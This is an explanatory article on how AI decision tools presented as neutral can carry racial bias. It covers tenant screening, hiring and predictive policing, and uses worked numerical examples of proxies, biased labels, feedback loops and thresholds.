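# Hidden racial bias in AI decision tools presented as neutral

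## The claim that AI systems carry the inequality of their society

A decision tool is software whose score, ranking, match or recommendation about a person informs a decision about them. Landlords use such tools to screen tenants, employers to sort applications, hospitals to select patients for extra care, police forces to match faces, and courts to estimate the risk of reoffending. Vendors and public bodies often present these tools as more objective than human judgement. Critics argue that they reproduce the inequality of the society that builds them, and that this harms racialised groups, meaning people whom a society sorts and treats as a race, whatever they call themselves.

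Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a disparity and a bias, terms that people tend to use interchangeably. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, whatever its cause. A bias is a systematic disparity that is not justified by the quality the tool's users want to measure.

Tenant screening is an everyday example. In May 2021 Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman from Malden, Massachusetts, applied for a flat and was refused based on a score from the screening company SafeRent. The score was 324, The Guardian reported in *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), and the accompanying 11-page report contained no explanation of how SafeRent had calculated it. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2022), an advocacy group on Louis's side, SafeRent had counted debts unrelated to renting and left out her housing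 voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid nearly 70% of the rent. SafeRent sent landlords a score and a report, and the landlords made the decision, ABC News explained in *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

Louis led a class action against SafeRent. In *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*, the plaintiffs alleged disparate impact on Black and Hispanic voucher holders. Disparate impact is the legal term for a practice that appears to treat everyone the same but harms one group more. Such a claim does not require proof that anyone entered an applicant's race into a computer. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that SafeRent settled in 2024 for more than $2.2 million and admitted no fault. The case therefore ended without a finding on whether the score was biased. *Mass rental applicants using housing vouchers settle discrimination lawsuit*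 (2024) quoted the company as saying that defending the score would divert time and resources from its main business.

### Gentelet and Mathieu's argument

Gentelet and Mathieu (2021) made the general argument that AI systems amplify certain kinds of discrimination, harming groups that their society has already marginalised. The Conversation Canada published their article, *How artificial intelligence reproduces and amplifies racism*, in French. At the time, Karine Gentelet, a sociologist and anthropologist at the Université du Québec en Outaouais, held the *Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence Chair 2020-2022* at OBVIA, a Quebec observatory on the effects of AI on society. Lily-Cannelle Mathieu was a master's student on the chair's team.

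Gentelet gave some of the reasoning in an April 2022 interview with The Canadian Press, which CTV News published as *Technology is a reflection of society*. Her clearest example was health data. People in some marginalised groups do not go to the doctor, so they are missing from the databases that researchers use to design drugs and document health problems. The inequality is in the data before anyone writes software. She also pointed to software that Immigration Canada had tested on refugee claimants and other migrants. She worried about recourse, because migrants who want to complain must do so to a country where they are not citizens. Behind both examples she saw a relation of power, in which rich northern countries fund and develop the technology and southern countries receive it.

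When patients are missing from a tool's data, there is reason to expect the tool to make errors for people like them. Migrants' lack of recourse makes any errors in immigration software likely to stay undiscovered, but it is not evidence of errors, because accurate software could also leave migrants with nowhere to appeal. Gentelet herself described the field as new and controversial, with a growing body of research and no unanimity.

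Gentelet and Lambert (2021), in *Social Justice*, argued that communities remain invisible to digital technologies either because society already marginalises them or because their needs are not a priority. In the accompanying research, *Le numérique et l’intelligence artificielle comme outil de justice sociale*, Gentelet, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne searched the web from 2019 to 2021 for digital projects that marginalised communities had built for themselves, then interviewed about ten people involved in them. The reasons for starting these projects included wrong or incomplete data and algorithmic discrimination. The research did not test any tools, so it can show why communities distrust official data but not how often a tool errs, or for whom.

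The authors do not oppose the technology itself. They asked for data that represent groups in proportion and for attention to the history of discrimination behind the records. *Social Justice Through Digital Empowerment* (Gentelet, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne, 2026), a later article on the same projects, describes communities that use digital tools to challenge their exclusion and keep control of their own data. On this view, a tool carries the inequality of the people who design and govern it, so different designers could produce a different tool.

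### Earlier sources of the argument

The idea predates current AI systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Langdon Winner, who stressed in 1978 that a technology benefits its developers most and does the most harm to people who are already disadvantaged. It dates algorithmic bias as a full academic field to the late 1990s, and to a 1996 paper in which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three types.

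Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, and exists before the software does. A credit history that reflects a family's lack of wealth would be an example. Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from how the system is built. EPFL's *The myth of neutrality in Generative AI* mentions soap dispensers that fail to detect darker skin, which are an example of this type. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the people or the setting differ from those the designers expected. If a company designed a score for tenants who pay the whole rent themselves and landlords applied it to voucher holders, the resulting bias would be emergent.

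Gentelet and Mathieu's claim is mainly about pre-existing bias, which needs a different remedy from other types of bias. A better sensor fixes the soap dispenser, but changing a scoring formula does not give a family the wealth it never had. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020), which takes up this older work, therefore ends by calling for remedies to the societal origins of bias as well as the bias in the software.

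The best-known statement of the case against neutrality is *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) by Safiya Umoja Noble, who trained in library and information science. She wrote of "technological redlining", after the practice in banking and real estate by which people of colour pay more for loans and insurance, especially if they live in poor neighbourhoods. She began with a Google search for "black girls" in autumn 2010, looking for things that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces, and the first result was a pornographic site. Later searches gave much the same results. She attributed these results to the values of the people who write the formulas, and to Google being an advertising company with no duty to return the best information. She rejected the word "glitch", which implies a rare failure in a nearly perfect system.

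Search engines do not usually score people for decisions, so Noble's case applies to decision tools only by analogy. Noble also reported that by August 2012, after an update to Google's algorithm, pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", though searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned it. American society had hardly changed in the meantime, so the new results are hard to explain if technology simply mirrors society. They fit better with the view that a company decides, search by search, how much of what is on the web to pass on.

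In August 2026, users similarly found that Google's AI summaries responded very differently to the phrase "I am alone with" depending on the nationality that followed it. One user found that, for an Indian or a Chinese man, the summaries advised moving to a crowded public place and calling an emergency contact if in danger. Google said that it had solved the problem, but Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, found that some answers still rested on prejudice. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, extended the experiment to other language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer written requests.

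The sociologist Ruha Benjamin's *Race after technology* (2019) comes closest to the subject of hidden bias. Benjamin coined the phrase "the New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South, for new technologies that reproduce existing inequities while people promote and perceive them "as more objective or progressive" than the openly discriminatory systems of the past. She described ordinary motives, such as efficiency, profit and even a wish for objectivity, rather than "racist programmers scheming in the dark corners of the web". Some of the designs she examined amplify racial hierarchies outright, many replicate social divisions by ignoring them, and others are meant to fix racial bias but do the opposite.

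The computer scientist Hugues Bersini objects to calling AI racist. He told The Brussels Times for *Is AI racist?* (2026) that racism requires a position or a feeling toward other people, that AI has neither, and that the label absolves the developers, who are "the only ones truly responsible". He partly agrees with the claim, since he also said that AI reflects humanity through its data and algorithms. His point about responsibility is valid, because the developers of Mary Louis's score, rather than society, chose which debts went into it.

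### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who call a tool neutral may mean that race is not among its inputs, that it applies the same rule to everyone, or that its outcomes are fair. Vendors can usually establish the first two by pointing to the tool's design. Nobody can tell from the code whether the outcomes are fair, because that depends on what happens when the tool is used.

Leaving race out of an AI tool's inputs can be sensible, but other inputs can still reveal it. Anna Sotnikova, a researcher at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, told the university that a career guidance tool should ask about interests and skills, and that attributes such as ethnicity may not be appropriate there. Élise Degrave, professor of digital law at the University of Namur, warned in The Brussels Times that postcodes and names, which in this role are called proxy features, can stand in for ethnic origin.

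A rule that ignores race and applies the same limit to everyone can produce unfair results, even without any proxy for race in the ordinary sense. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white applicants want flats in the same building, and that all 200 would pay the rent on time. The landlord refuses anyone with more than $5,000 of debt. Because the Black applicants' families had less wealth to fall back on, 40 of the Black applicants owe more than that, compared with 20 of the white applicants. The landlord therefore refuses 40 Black and 20 white applicants who would have paid on time.

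Although the example is invented, the link between debt and history is real. Ariel Nelson, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, said that racial disparities in credit scores reflect and perpetuate past disparities in wealth, because a poor score keeps a family from getting loans it might use to build wealth.

The verdict depends on the assumption that all 200 would pay. A landlord could reply that people in debt fall behind more often, and if so, part of the gap would be a disparity but not a bias. This is the usual defence of scoring tools, and only data on who actually paid can settle it. Some people also believe that fairness can require no more than a uniform rule, whatever the results. They will see no bias in the example, and no audit will change their minds, because the disagreement is about values.

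### Exclusion, over-representation and worse performance

The general claim yields three patterns that researchers can look for in actual systems.

Exclusion means that a group is missing, or nearly missing, from the data, like the people in Gentelet's example who do not see doctors. Over-representation means that a group turns up in the records more often than its conduct warrants. Benjamin's example is California's gang database, where 87% of the entries were Black or Latino people. That share alone proves little, since nobody knows the true make-up of the state's gangs. An audit provided better evidence of bad records when it found babies under the age of one on the list, some of them recorded as "self-described gang members". Worse performance means that the tool makes more mistakes about one group than about another. *AI technologies — like police facial recognition — discriminate against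 people of colour* (Bailey, Burkell and Steeves, 2020) makes this charge against face recognition that developers had trained and tuned on white faces.

Evidence for one pattern is not evidence for the others, though the same people may experience all of them. They may have too few entries in hospital records and too many in police records, and facial recognition may misidentify them. The remedies can also conflict. Collecting more data is the natural remedy for exclusion, but it may harm a neighbourhood that is already over-policed.

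### How a model learns, and how to count its errors

Most current decision tools use machine learning. The programmer does not write the rule because, according to the Canadian news site Pieuvre.ca, the computer works out for itself how to do the task efficiently from an enormous quantity of data. To build a tenant score, for example, the developer would gather records of past tenants, called the training data. Each record holds features, such as income and debts, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict, such as whether the tenant fell behind on rent. The training program starts with an arbitrary formula, predicts the label for each past tenant, measures the error, and adjusts the weights in the formula to reduce it, repeating these steps many times. The developer then applies the finished formula to new applicants, and the landlord or the vendor picks a cut-off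 above which the tool flags an applicant as a risk.

A model is trained only to match its labels. Often the label is a proxy target, a stand-in for something the user wants to know but cannot observe, such as an arrest used in place of a crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, even a model that predicts arrests perfectly will overestimate that group's crime relative to other groups.

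Researchers compare a few rates to see how a tool treats two groups. The table gives invented figures for a landlord who ran a screening tool on 2,000 applicants, let them all move in regardless of its advice, and waited a year.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fell behind on rent | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged as a risk | 200 | 500 |
| Flagged, and fell behind | 120 | 300 |
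| Flagged, but paid on time | 80 | 200 |
| **Base rate**: share of the group with the recorded outcome (falling behind) | 20% | 40% |
| **Selection rate**: share with the favourable result (no flag) | 80% | 50% |
| **Predictive value**: share of flagged people who fell behind | 60% | 60% |
| **False positive rate**: share of on-time payers whom the tool flagged | 10% | 33% |
| **False negative rate**: share of late payers whom the tool missed | 40% | 25% |

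The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 50% over 80%, or about 0.63. In this example, 60% of flagged applicants in each group do fall behind, so a flag means the same thing in both. Yet a reliable tenant in group B is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one in group A, while late payers in group A go unflagged more often. The vendor could quote the predictive value and a tenants' union the false positive rate, and both figures would be correct. Gaps in false positive rates occur in practice. Pieuvre.ca describes a 2019 study from Spain of software that estimates whether young offenders will reoffend. The software wrongly classed men of foreign origin as high-risk twice as often as men of Spanish origin.

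In practice, landlords refuse applicants the tool flags and never learn which of them would have paid. They therefore don't know the tool's false positive rate, which is one ordinary way a bias can stay hidden.

A paired test avoids this problem. The experimenter submits cases that differ only in a sign of race, such as a name, and compares the answers. Benjamin opens with the classic example, in which job seekers with white-sounding first names got 50% more callbacks than equally qualified ones with Black-sounding names, a gap equivalent to about eight years of experience. The employers in that study were people, so replacing a biased tool with human judgment may not remove the bias.

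### What would count against the claim

"Technology is a reflection of society" is too loose to test as it stands, because it fits opposite outcomes. If a search engine returns racist results, they reflect society, and if the company removes them, the removal reflects the protests. Noble's argument has some of this difficulty, because she concedes that the results for "black girls" improved but still holds, citing new incidents, that oppression is fundamental to how the web operates. The claim becomes testable when it is divided into three parts: that tools reproduce inequality, that they amplify it, and that their neutral appearance conceals it.

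The claim that AI systems carry the inequality of their society would be in doubt if audits regularly found that training data represented racialised groups proportionately, if the labels agreed with independent measures of the same conduct, and if error rates were equal across groups. Paired tests in which changing the name made no difference to the result would also count against the claim. A single unbiased tool would show only that such tools are possible.

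The claim that an AI tool amplifies inequality requires a comparison with whatever the tool replaced. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Une perspective d'équité en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (2021) calls AI a double-edged sword because users can check its statistical predictions, which may help marginalised groups where biased people used to decide. If a tool leaves a smaller gap between groups than the officials it replaced did, it still reproduces inequality but reduces it rather than amplifying it.

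Whether a score conceals discrimination depends on how the people who read it respond. Degrave said in The Brussels Times that an algorithm can give discrimination "the appearance of scientific objectivity", but only studies of actual users can show whether they defer to it. Unia, Belgium's anti-discrimination body, has so far received relatively few complaints that people explicitly identified as algorithmic discrimination, but complaints are a poor guide to how common it is. There may be little of it, or victims may be unable to see it. Nadine Brauns, who works on policy at Unia, pointed out that automation makes it harder to identify the criteria behind a decision.

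The claim would be hardest to defend if a model's bias disappeared or changed direction while society stayed the same. After a language model has learned from raw text, developers shape its behaviour in a stage called post-training. If post-training can turn a model that marks down Black applicants into one that treats them equally or favours them, then the inequality in the training text does not determine the result, and the developers' choices explain more of it than the word "reflection" implies.

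## How unequal conditions become unequal predictions

Inequality can enter a tool through developers' choices as well as from the surrounding society, and the right fix depends on where it enters. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) imagine two colleagues who each find that a model works badly for women. One colleague's model detects heart attacks but misses more of them in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. The other colleague's model picks lab technicians from their résumés. It was trained on ratings that people gave to past candidates, and it rates few women as suitable. He also adds many more women's records, but his model doesn't improve. More data helped the first model because it had too few examples of women, but the second had learned from unfair ratings, and the added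 records contained more of them.

Suresh and Guttag consider the common phrase "biased data" too vague to be useful because it covers both cases. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014; published in the *California Law Review* in 2016) makes a similar argument about employers. Barocas and Selbst argue that a model can reproduce the prejudice of earlier decision-makers or the wider biases of society, and that it can also find useful patterns that are really patterns of existing exclusion. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) summarises the argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

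Most of these problems have one of four sources. The sample may contain too few people from a group. The measurement may record the same conduct differently in different groups. The objective, which covers what the training program minimises and how the user turns scores into decisions, may favour the overall result over one group's. Or the data may accurately record an unequal society.

### Recorded crime in place of crime

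Suppose that in each of two groups, 20% of people commit an offence in a given year. The police patrol one group's streets heavily and record 60% of its offences, but only 30% of the other group's. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of offences that the police record:

- Heavily policed group: 20% × 60% = 12%
- Lightly policed group: 20% × 30% = 6%

Even a model trained perfectly on these records will rate one group as twice as risky as the other, because the fault is in the measurement. The usual accuracy test will not reveal this fault, because the developer tests the model on more records from the same police force, and the model's prediction of 12% matches the 12% in the test data. Barocas and Selbst made this point about hiring, where an employer with biased records has no unbiased ones to compare them with.

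Collecting more records would not help either. In an earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), Suresh and Guttag noted that enough data will average out purely random errors but not errors that depend on the group. Even a large error does little harm to the comparison if it is the same for everyone. If the police recorded 45% of offences in both groups, the records would show 9% for each, which is far too low but correctly shows no difference between them.

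Developers can fix this by using a better label or correcting the existing one. A developer who knew what share of each group's offences the police record could divide the recorded rates of 12% and 6% by those shares and recover the true rate of 20% for both groups. But police records alone cannot supply those shares, because the records would look the same if the groups really offended at 12% and 6% and the police recorded everything. Telling these situations apart requires an independent measure, such as a survey. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. That is a little too strong for drug offences, since health surveys ask people about their own drug use, but such checks are harder to find for most other crimes.

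Other proxy targets fail in similar ways. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a factory that counts workers' mistakes but inspects one site more often, which makes that site's workers appear worse. A diagnosis is a poor label for illness if doctors underdiagnose some groups, and a medical bill is a poor one if some patients receive less care for the same illness.

A label can also be accurate but too narrow. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition counts against them, even if they outperform their colleagues in every other way. The lateness records are accurate, but the company is wrong to judge all of someone's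 work by punctuality. An employer can avoid this mistake by comparing how several definitions affect each group before choosing one.

### From a two-to-one gap to all against none

A risk estimate affects people only once someone sets a cut-off for acting on it. Suppose a tool has little information about people beyond their group, and estimates a 12% risk for everyone in the heavily policed group and 6% for everyone in the other. The two groups behave the same, but the police records make one look twice as risky. If the tool's user sets the cut-off at 10%, the tool flags everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, which widens the gap further. With a cut-off of 5% the tool would flag everybody, and with one of 13% it would flag nobody.

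More information about individuals can undo this amplification. Suppose the tool is also given a fact that separates people with a recorded risk of 30% from people with no recorded risk. For the averages to stay at 12% and 6%, 40% of the heavily policed group and 20% of the other group must have the 30% risk. The same 10% cut-off now flags 40% and 20%, so the gap is two to one again. The groups still offend equally, so this remaining gap reflects the original measurement error.

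Barocas and Selbst call the lack of detail a problem of granularity. Employers rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university, partly because that information is free. Some minorities graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so employers who rely on reputation overlook skilled members of those groups more often. Some companies that use better evidence of skill have found that their workforce became more diverse, but an employer may decide that such evidence is not worth the expense.

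The other repair is to change the decision rule. A tax office could inspect people in proportion to their estimated risk. If the estimates for two groups were 12% and 6%, it would inspect the first group twice as often as the second, instead of inspecting only the first. The problem therefore comes partly from the objective and partly from how little information the tool has. Real tools usually have many inputs, so they should rarely select everyone in one group and no one in another, but applying a cut-off to a rough score can still produce a smaller version of this effect. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report amplification in models trained on data from COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use.

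### How a small group loses to a large one

Training programs usually search for the rule with the fewest errors overall. Suppose the training data contain 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, and there are two possible rules. One is wrong about 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority, which makes 45 + 30 = 75 errors. The other is wrong about 10% of each group, which makes 90 + 10 = 100 errors. The program selects the first rule, even though its error rate is six times as high for the minority as for the majority.

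The fault in this example is an objective that counts errors without regard to whose they are, combined with the small number of minority cases. The measurements are all accurate, and the sample may match the population exactly. If the minority's share of the data is *m*, the lopsided rule has an overall error rate of 5% × (1 − *m*) + 30% × *m*, which equals the even rule's 10% when *m* is 20%. Above that share, minimizing overall error would favor the even rule without any special instruction.

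A developer can therefore collect more minority cases or give the existing ones more weight. If both groups count equally, the lopsided rule's average error rate is 17.5% and the even rule's is 10%. But in the original population of 1,000, the even rule makes 20 fewer errors among the minority and 45 more among the majority. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the errors harm the people affected and how much weight one gives to equal treatment.

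Small samples also make estimates less certain. If the true rate of some outcome is 20%, an estimate from 900 people will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points, and one from 100 people by about 4 points. Suresh and Guttag observe in the earlier version of their paper that a group making up 5% of the population will probably get a weaker model even from a perfect sample. Representative data may therefore not be enough, and a developer may have to give a small group a larger share of the data than it has of the population.

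The ordinary test can miss this problem too. If the developer tries the lopsided rule on another 1,000 people with the same make-up, it will be right about 92.5% of them. The developer will see the 30% error rate only by calculating the results for each group separately. Some technical choices widen the gap between groups. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which developers shrank a model to save computing power, or trained it in a way that protects the privacy of individual records. In both cases, accuracy fell most for the groups with the fewest examples.

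Extra data will not help if the same input means different things in different groups but the model can only treat it one way. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Studies suggest that its levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single formula may suit no group well, even when all groups are equally represented in the data. Fixing this requires a more flexible model, which may need to know the patient's ethnicity.

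### When a model copies past decisions

The model for choosing lab technicians failed because its labels were other people's opinions. Suppose 100 equally qualified people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and the managers hire 60 from one group and 30 from the other. A model trained to predict who gets hired will rate the second group half as likely to be hired. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of historically Black colleges. A model trained on that employer's decisions treats the rejections as correct answers and learns to repeat them. St George's, a London medical school, had this problem in the 1980s with a program based on its past admissions.

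The fault is again in the measurement, since the label records what managers thought of people rather than how good they were. An obvious fix is to train the model on later outcomes, such as how well employees did their jobs. But employers know this only for the people they hired, just as landlords learn only whether the tenants they accepted paid the rent. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proved that prejudice in choosing whom to hire can bias the model in the opposite direction.

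They use the example of police officers who search pedestrians for contraband. Suppose that half of all pedestrians, Black and white alike, behave nervously. Of the nervous ones 40% carry contraband, and of the calm ones 10%, so the true rate is 25% in both groups. Officers can see who is nervous, but do not write it down. They search white pedestrians only if they are nervous, and they search every Black pedestrian. A developer then trains a model on the police records, which include race but not behaviour. The model's estimates depend on which label the developer chooses:

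| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an officer searched the person | 50% | 100% |
| Whether an officer searched the person and found contraband, with everyone else counted as carrying none | 20% | 25% |
| Whether a search found contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 40% | 25% |

A model trained on either of the first two labels reproduces the officers' bias, but a model trained on the third reverses it. Officers searched only the white pedestrians who looked suspicious, and 40% of those searches succeeded. The model wrongly applies that rate to all white pedestrians. Officers also searched many calm Black pedestrians, which lowered the success rate for Black pedestrians to 25%, their true rate. In general, the more biased the officers are, the more favourable the third model is to the group they are biased against. Similarly,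 if a manager hires only outstanding Black applicants, those employees' records will make Black applicants in general look better.

Rambachan and Roth state the conditions for this reversal. Outcomes must be known only for the people the decision-maker selected, and the decision-maker must hold the groups to different standards and see something that the data leave out. They also assume that outcomes are recorded honestly. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore it on white ones, the result no longer follows. A reversed bias is not necessarily fair. In the table, the third model is accurate for Black pedestrians but much too harsh on white ones. The reversal could even hurt a group that someone had tried to help. If a lender relaxed its standards for one group, more of that group's borrowers would default, and a model trained on their repayments would give the group lower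 scores.

This is a serious objection to the general claim that prejudice in the data must appear in the predictions. But it does not apply to tools whose labels are the human decisions themselves, and Rambachan and Roth note that such labels are common in research on automated hiring. To judge whether a tool inherits the bias of its users' past decisions, one therefore needs to know what label the developer chose.

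### Why deleting race rarely removes it

In the earlier example, the two groups had recorded offending rates of 12% and 6%. If the groups are the same size, and 80% of the heavily policed group lives in the north of the city while 80% of the other group lives in the south, the average recorded rate is 80% × 12% + 20% × 6% = 10.8% in the north and 7.2% in the south. If the developer then deletes group membership from the inputs, a model that uses only postcodes and has a cut-off of 10% will still flag everyone in the north, including 80% of the heavily policed group and 20% of the other.

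Adding inputs can make predictions follow race more closely, even when race itself is not an input. Suppose the model also sees first names, which indicate a person's group as accurately as postcodes do and independently of them. Someone with both a northern postcode and a name typical of the heavily policed group has a 94% chance of belonging to it. The recorded rate is about 11.6% for people with both signs and 9% for people with only one. The same cut-off now flags 64% of the heavily policed group and 4% of the other, so the ratio between the shares flagged rises from 4:1 to 16:1.

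Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls such inputs "redundant encodings". In the example, the offending rate within each group is the same in the north as in the south, so postcodes help the model only because they reveal group membership. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases like this, where a practice is useful to a firm at least partly because of its unequal effect. The firm need not intend to discriminate, and may know only that the practice works.

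A developer can look for this by checking whether the postcode still predicts the outcome among people of the same race. But the check requires data on race, so a developer who has deleted those data can't run it. American law makes the difficulty worse. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes a paradox in which a firm must not consider race to avoid treating people differently, but must consider it to avoid a disparate impact. He proposes altering the training data before training the model, rather than blocking the information about race. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compares faith in neutral algorithms to the older ideal of a colour-blind constitution, which critical race scholars criticised for hiding structural inequality.

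In the example, the postcode passes on a gap that the police records created. If the police recorded offences equally, the rates in the north and the south would be the same, and the postcode would do no harm. Correcting the label would therefore work better than deleting inputs one by one.

Other proxy features do predict something real. Evolv, a company that estimated how soon employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Barocas and Selbst told the commission that Evolv left distance out of its tool because housing is racially segregated, while other companies went on using it. A better label would not have helped, since the records of who quit may have been entirely correct. The fault lies with the society that segregated the housing. Dropping the input could address the problem, but it would make the employer's predictions somewhat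 less accurate. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely an input must correlate with race before it becomes worrying, or how relevant to the job it must be to justify keeping it.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Many tools influence the data they later learn from. Police find crime where they patrol, so if a tool sends patrols to places with much recorded crime, those places will produce still more records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this loop with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

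An urn of red and black balls can model predictive policing, with each colour standing for the recorded crimes in one of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. A neighbourhood with more balls is patrolled more often, which gives the officer more chances to find crimes there and add more balls.

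Ensign and colleagues generously assume that officers find crime at its true rate in any neighbourhood they visit, without prejudice or mismeasurement. The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime. Yet when two neighbourhoods have exactly the same crime rate, the urn model does not reliably lead to an equal split. Each neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols depends on chance, with the odds set by the number of balls of each colour at the start. With one ball of each colour, every division of patrols is equally likely, including nine to one.

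If the rates differ slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose they are 10% and 11%. The correct division would send about 52% of patrols to the second neighbourhood. When that neighbourhood has half the balls in the urn, the next new ball has a 52.4% chance of coming from there, so its share tends to rise. When it has 90% of the balls, the chance is 90.8%. The chance is always slightly higher than the neighbourhood's current share, so the share keeps drifting towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the urn will end up sending every patrol to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate.

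They then used figures from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled for an earlier study. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. Estimates of actual drug use, based on a health survey, implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it got 100%. It also got 100% when they compared it with a randomly chosen area, although the estimates implied a share of 61.0%. The random area had started with only 7 recorded incidents, compared with 609 in the first area, even though its estimated daily drug use was almost two-thirds as high.

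Police also learn of crimes from residents, whose reports do not depend on where patrols go. Including these reports weakens the loop considerably. If reports and patrol findings count equally, the first Oakland area's share is about 60% under Ensign and colleagues' equations, not far above the correct 56.7%. But the equations rest on the doubtful assumption that residents of every neighbourhood report crime at its true rate. When the team simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police departments have used, its predictions still appeared vulnerable to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported incidents.

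The sample is skewed because earlier predictions determine where new data are collected. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that patrols discover. If police spend 90% of their days in one area and 10% in another, they would discard 90% of the incidents that patrols discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. The remaining records are then proportional to crime, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the correct shares. The method might fail if patrols find crime more easily in one area than in another, as in the example with recording rates of 60% and 30%.

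These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show that a runaway feedback loop is possible, not how often one has occurred. The model does not include race, but the loop becomes racial where neighbourhoods are segregated and the first records come from police who watched some groups more closely. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a neighbourhood with many immigrants and average crime. If police watch it more closely, they record more crime there, and those records then appear to justify the extra attention.

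### When the data are right

A vendor can accept all of this and still object that groups differ in ways that matter. People who went to worse schools have, on average, learned less. A tool that showed no gap where one exists would be inaccurate, and it might do harm, for instance by steering people into loans they cannot repay.

The objection has some merit, because part of a recorded gap can be real. Suppose the true offending rates are 16% and 12%, and the police record 75% of offences in the first group and 50% in the second. The records again show rates of 12% and 6%, but the two-to-one ratio is now the product of a real ratio of 1.33 and a recording ratio of 1.5. In this case, critics who attributed the whole gap to bias would be wrong, and so would a vendor who treated all of it as real.

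If the whole gap is real and the tool measures what its users want to know, the result is a disparity, not a bias. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, likewise argue that bias has meaning only relative to a goal. But an accurate prediction can make an old injustice worse. Suppose two loan applicants have equal incomes, but the first has $40,000 in savings and the second has $10,000, because employers discriminated against the second applicant's parents. The lender's data correctly show that people with less than $20,000 in savings default more often, so the lender approves only the first applicant. That applicant buys a house, which gains $60,000 in value over ten years, while the second keeps renting. The wealth gap between them has grown from $30,000 to $90,000 without a mistake in the data or the model.

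In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), the philosopher and legal scholar Deborah Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as a sexist manager's performance reviews, from injustice that accurate data record. She expects the first kind to decline as data collection improves, leaving the second as the larger problem. In one of her examples, an applicant named Aliyah lacks the skills employers want because the state underfunded her school. An employer who rejects her for that reason judges her skills correctly but also extends the harm done by the underfunding, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

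Hellman argues that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, but other reasons can outweigh it, so she does not conclude that the employer must hire Aliyah. She holds that the employer bears some responsibility for the effects of its hiring criteria because it chose them, though less than the state does. This is her answer to the objection that the employer did not underfund the school and should not have to make up for it. She admits that her account of how closely an actor must be involved in the earlier injustice is rough, and people who think employers owe applicants only an accurate assessment will probably not accept it.

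Predictions based on past patterns can also be wrong about individuals, even if the overall pattern is right. In 2020, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, awarded grades with an algorithm that relied on historical grade distributions. According to *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, this reliance led the algorithm to raise grades at small private schools and lower them at larger state schools, where more of the students have historically been Black, Asian or from other ethnic minorities. An excellent student at a school with poor past results could lose marks because of students who had left years before. The algorithm may have worked exactly as its designers intended, although politicians and the press called this a technical failure.

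When the fault is in society, neither a larger sample nor a more accurate label will remove it. Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers could over- or under-sample some cases so that the training data no longer reproduce the historical pattern. The data would then reflect the present less accurately, but the result would be fairer. Barocas and Selbst point to changes outside the model. An employer that finds certain employees do worse can offer more training or make the workplace less hostile to them, and the old predictions may then no longer be true.

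Algorithms may even make such choices easier to discuss. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms make trade-offs between competing values visible and, with the right safeguards, could promote equity. The lender in the example can estimate how many more defaults it would face, and how many more families would get a house, if it lowered the savings requirement to $10,000, which a loan officer who goes by instinct could not do.

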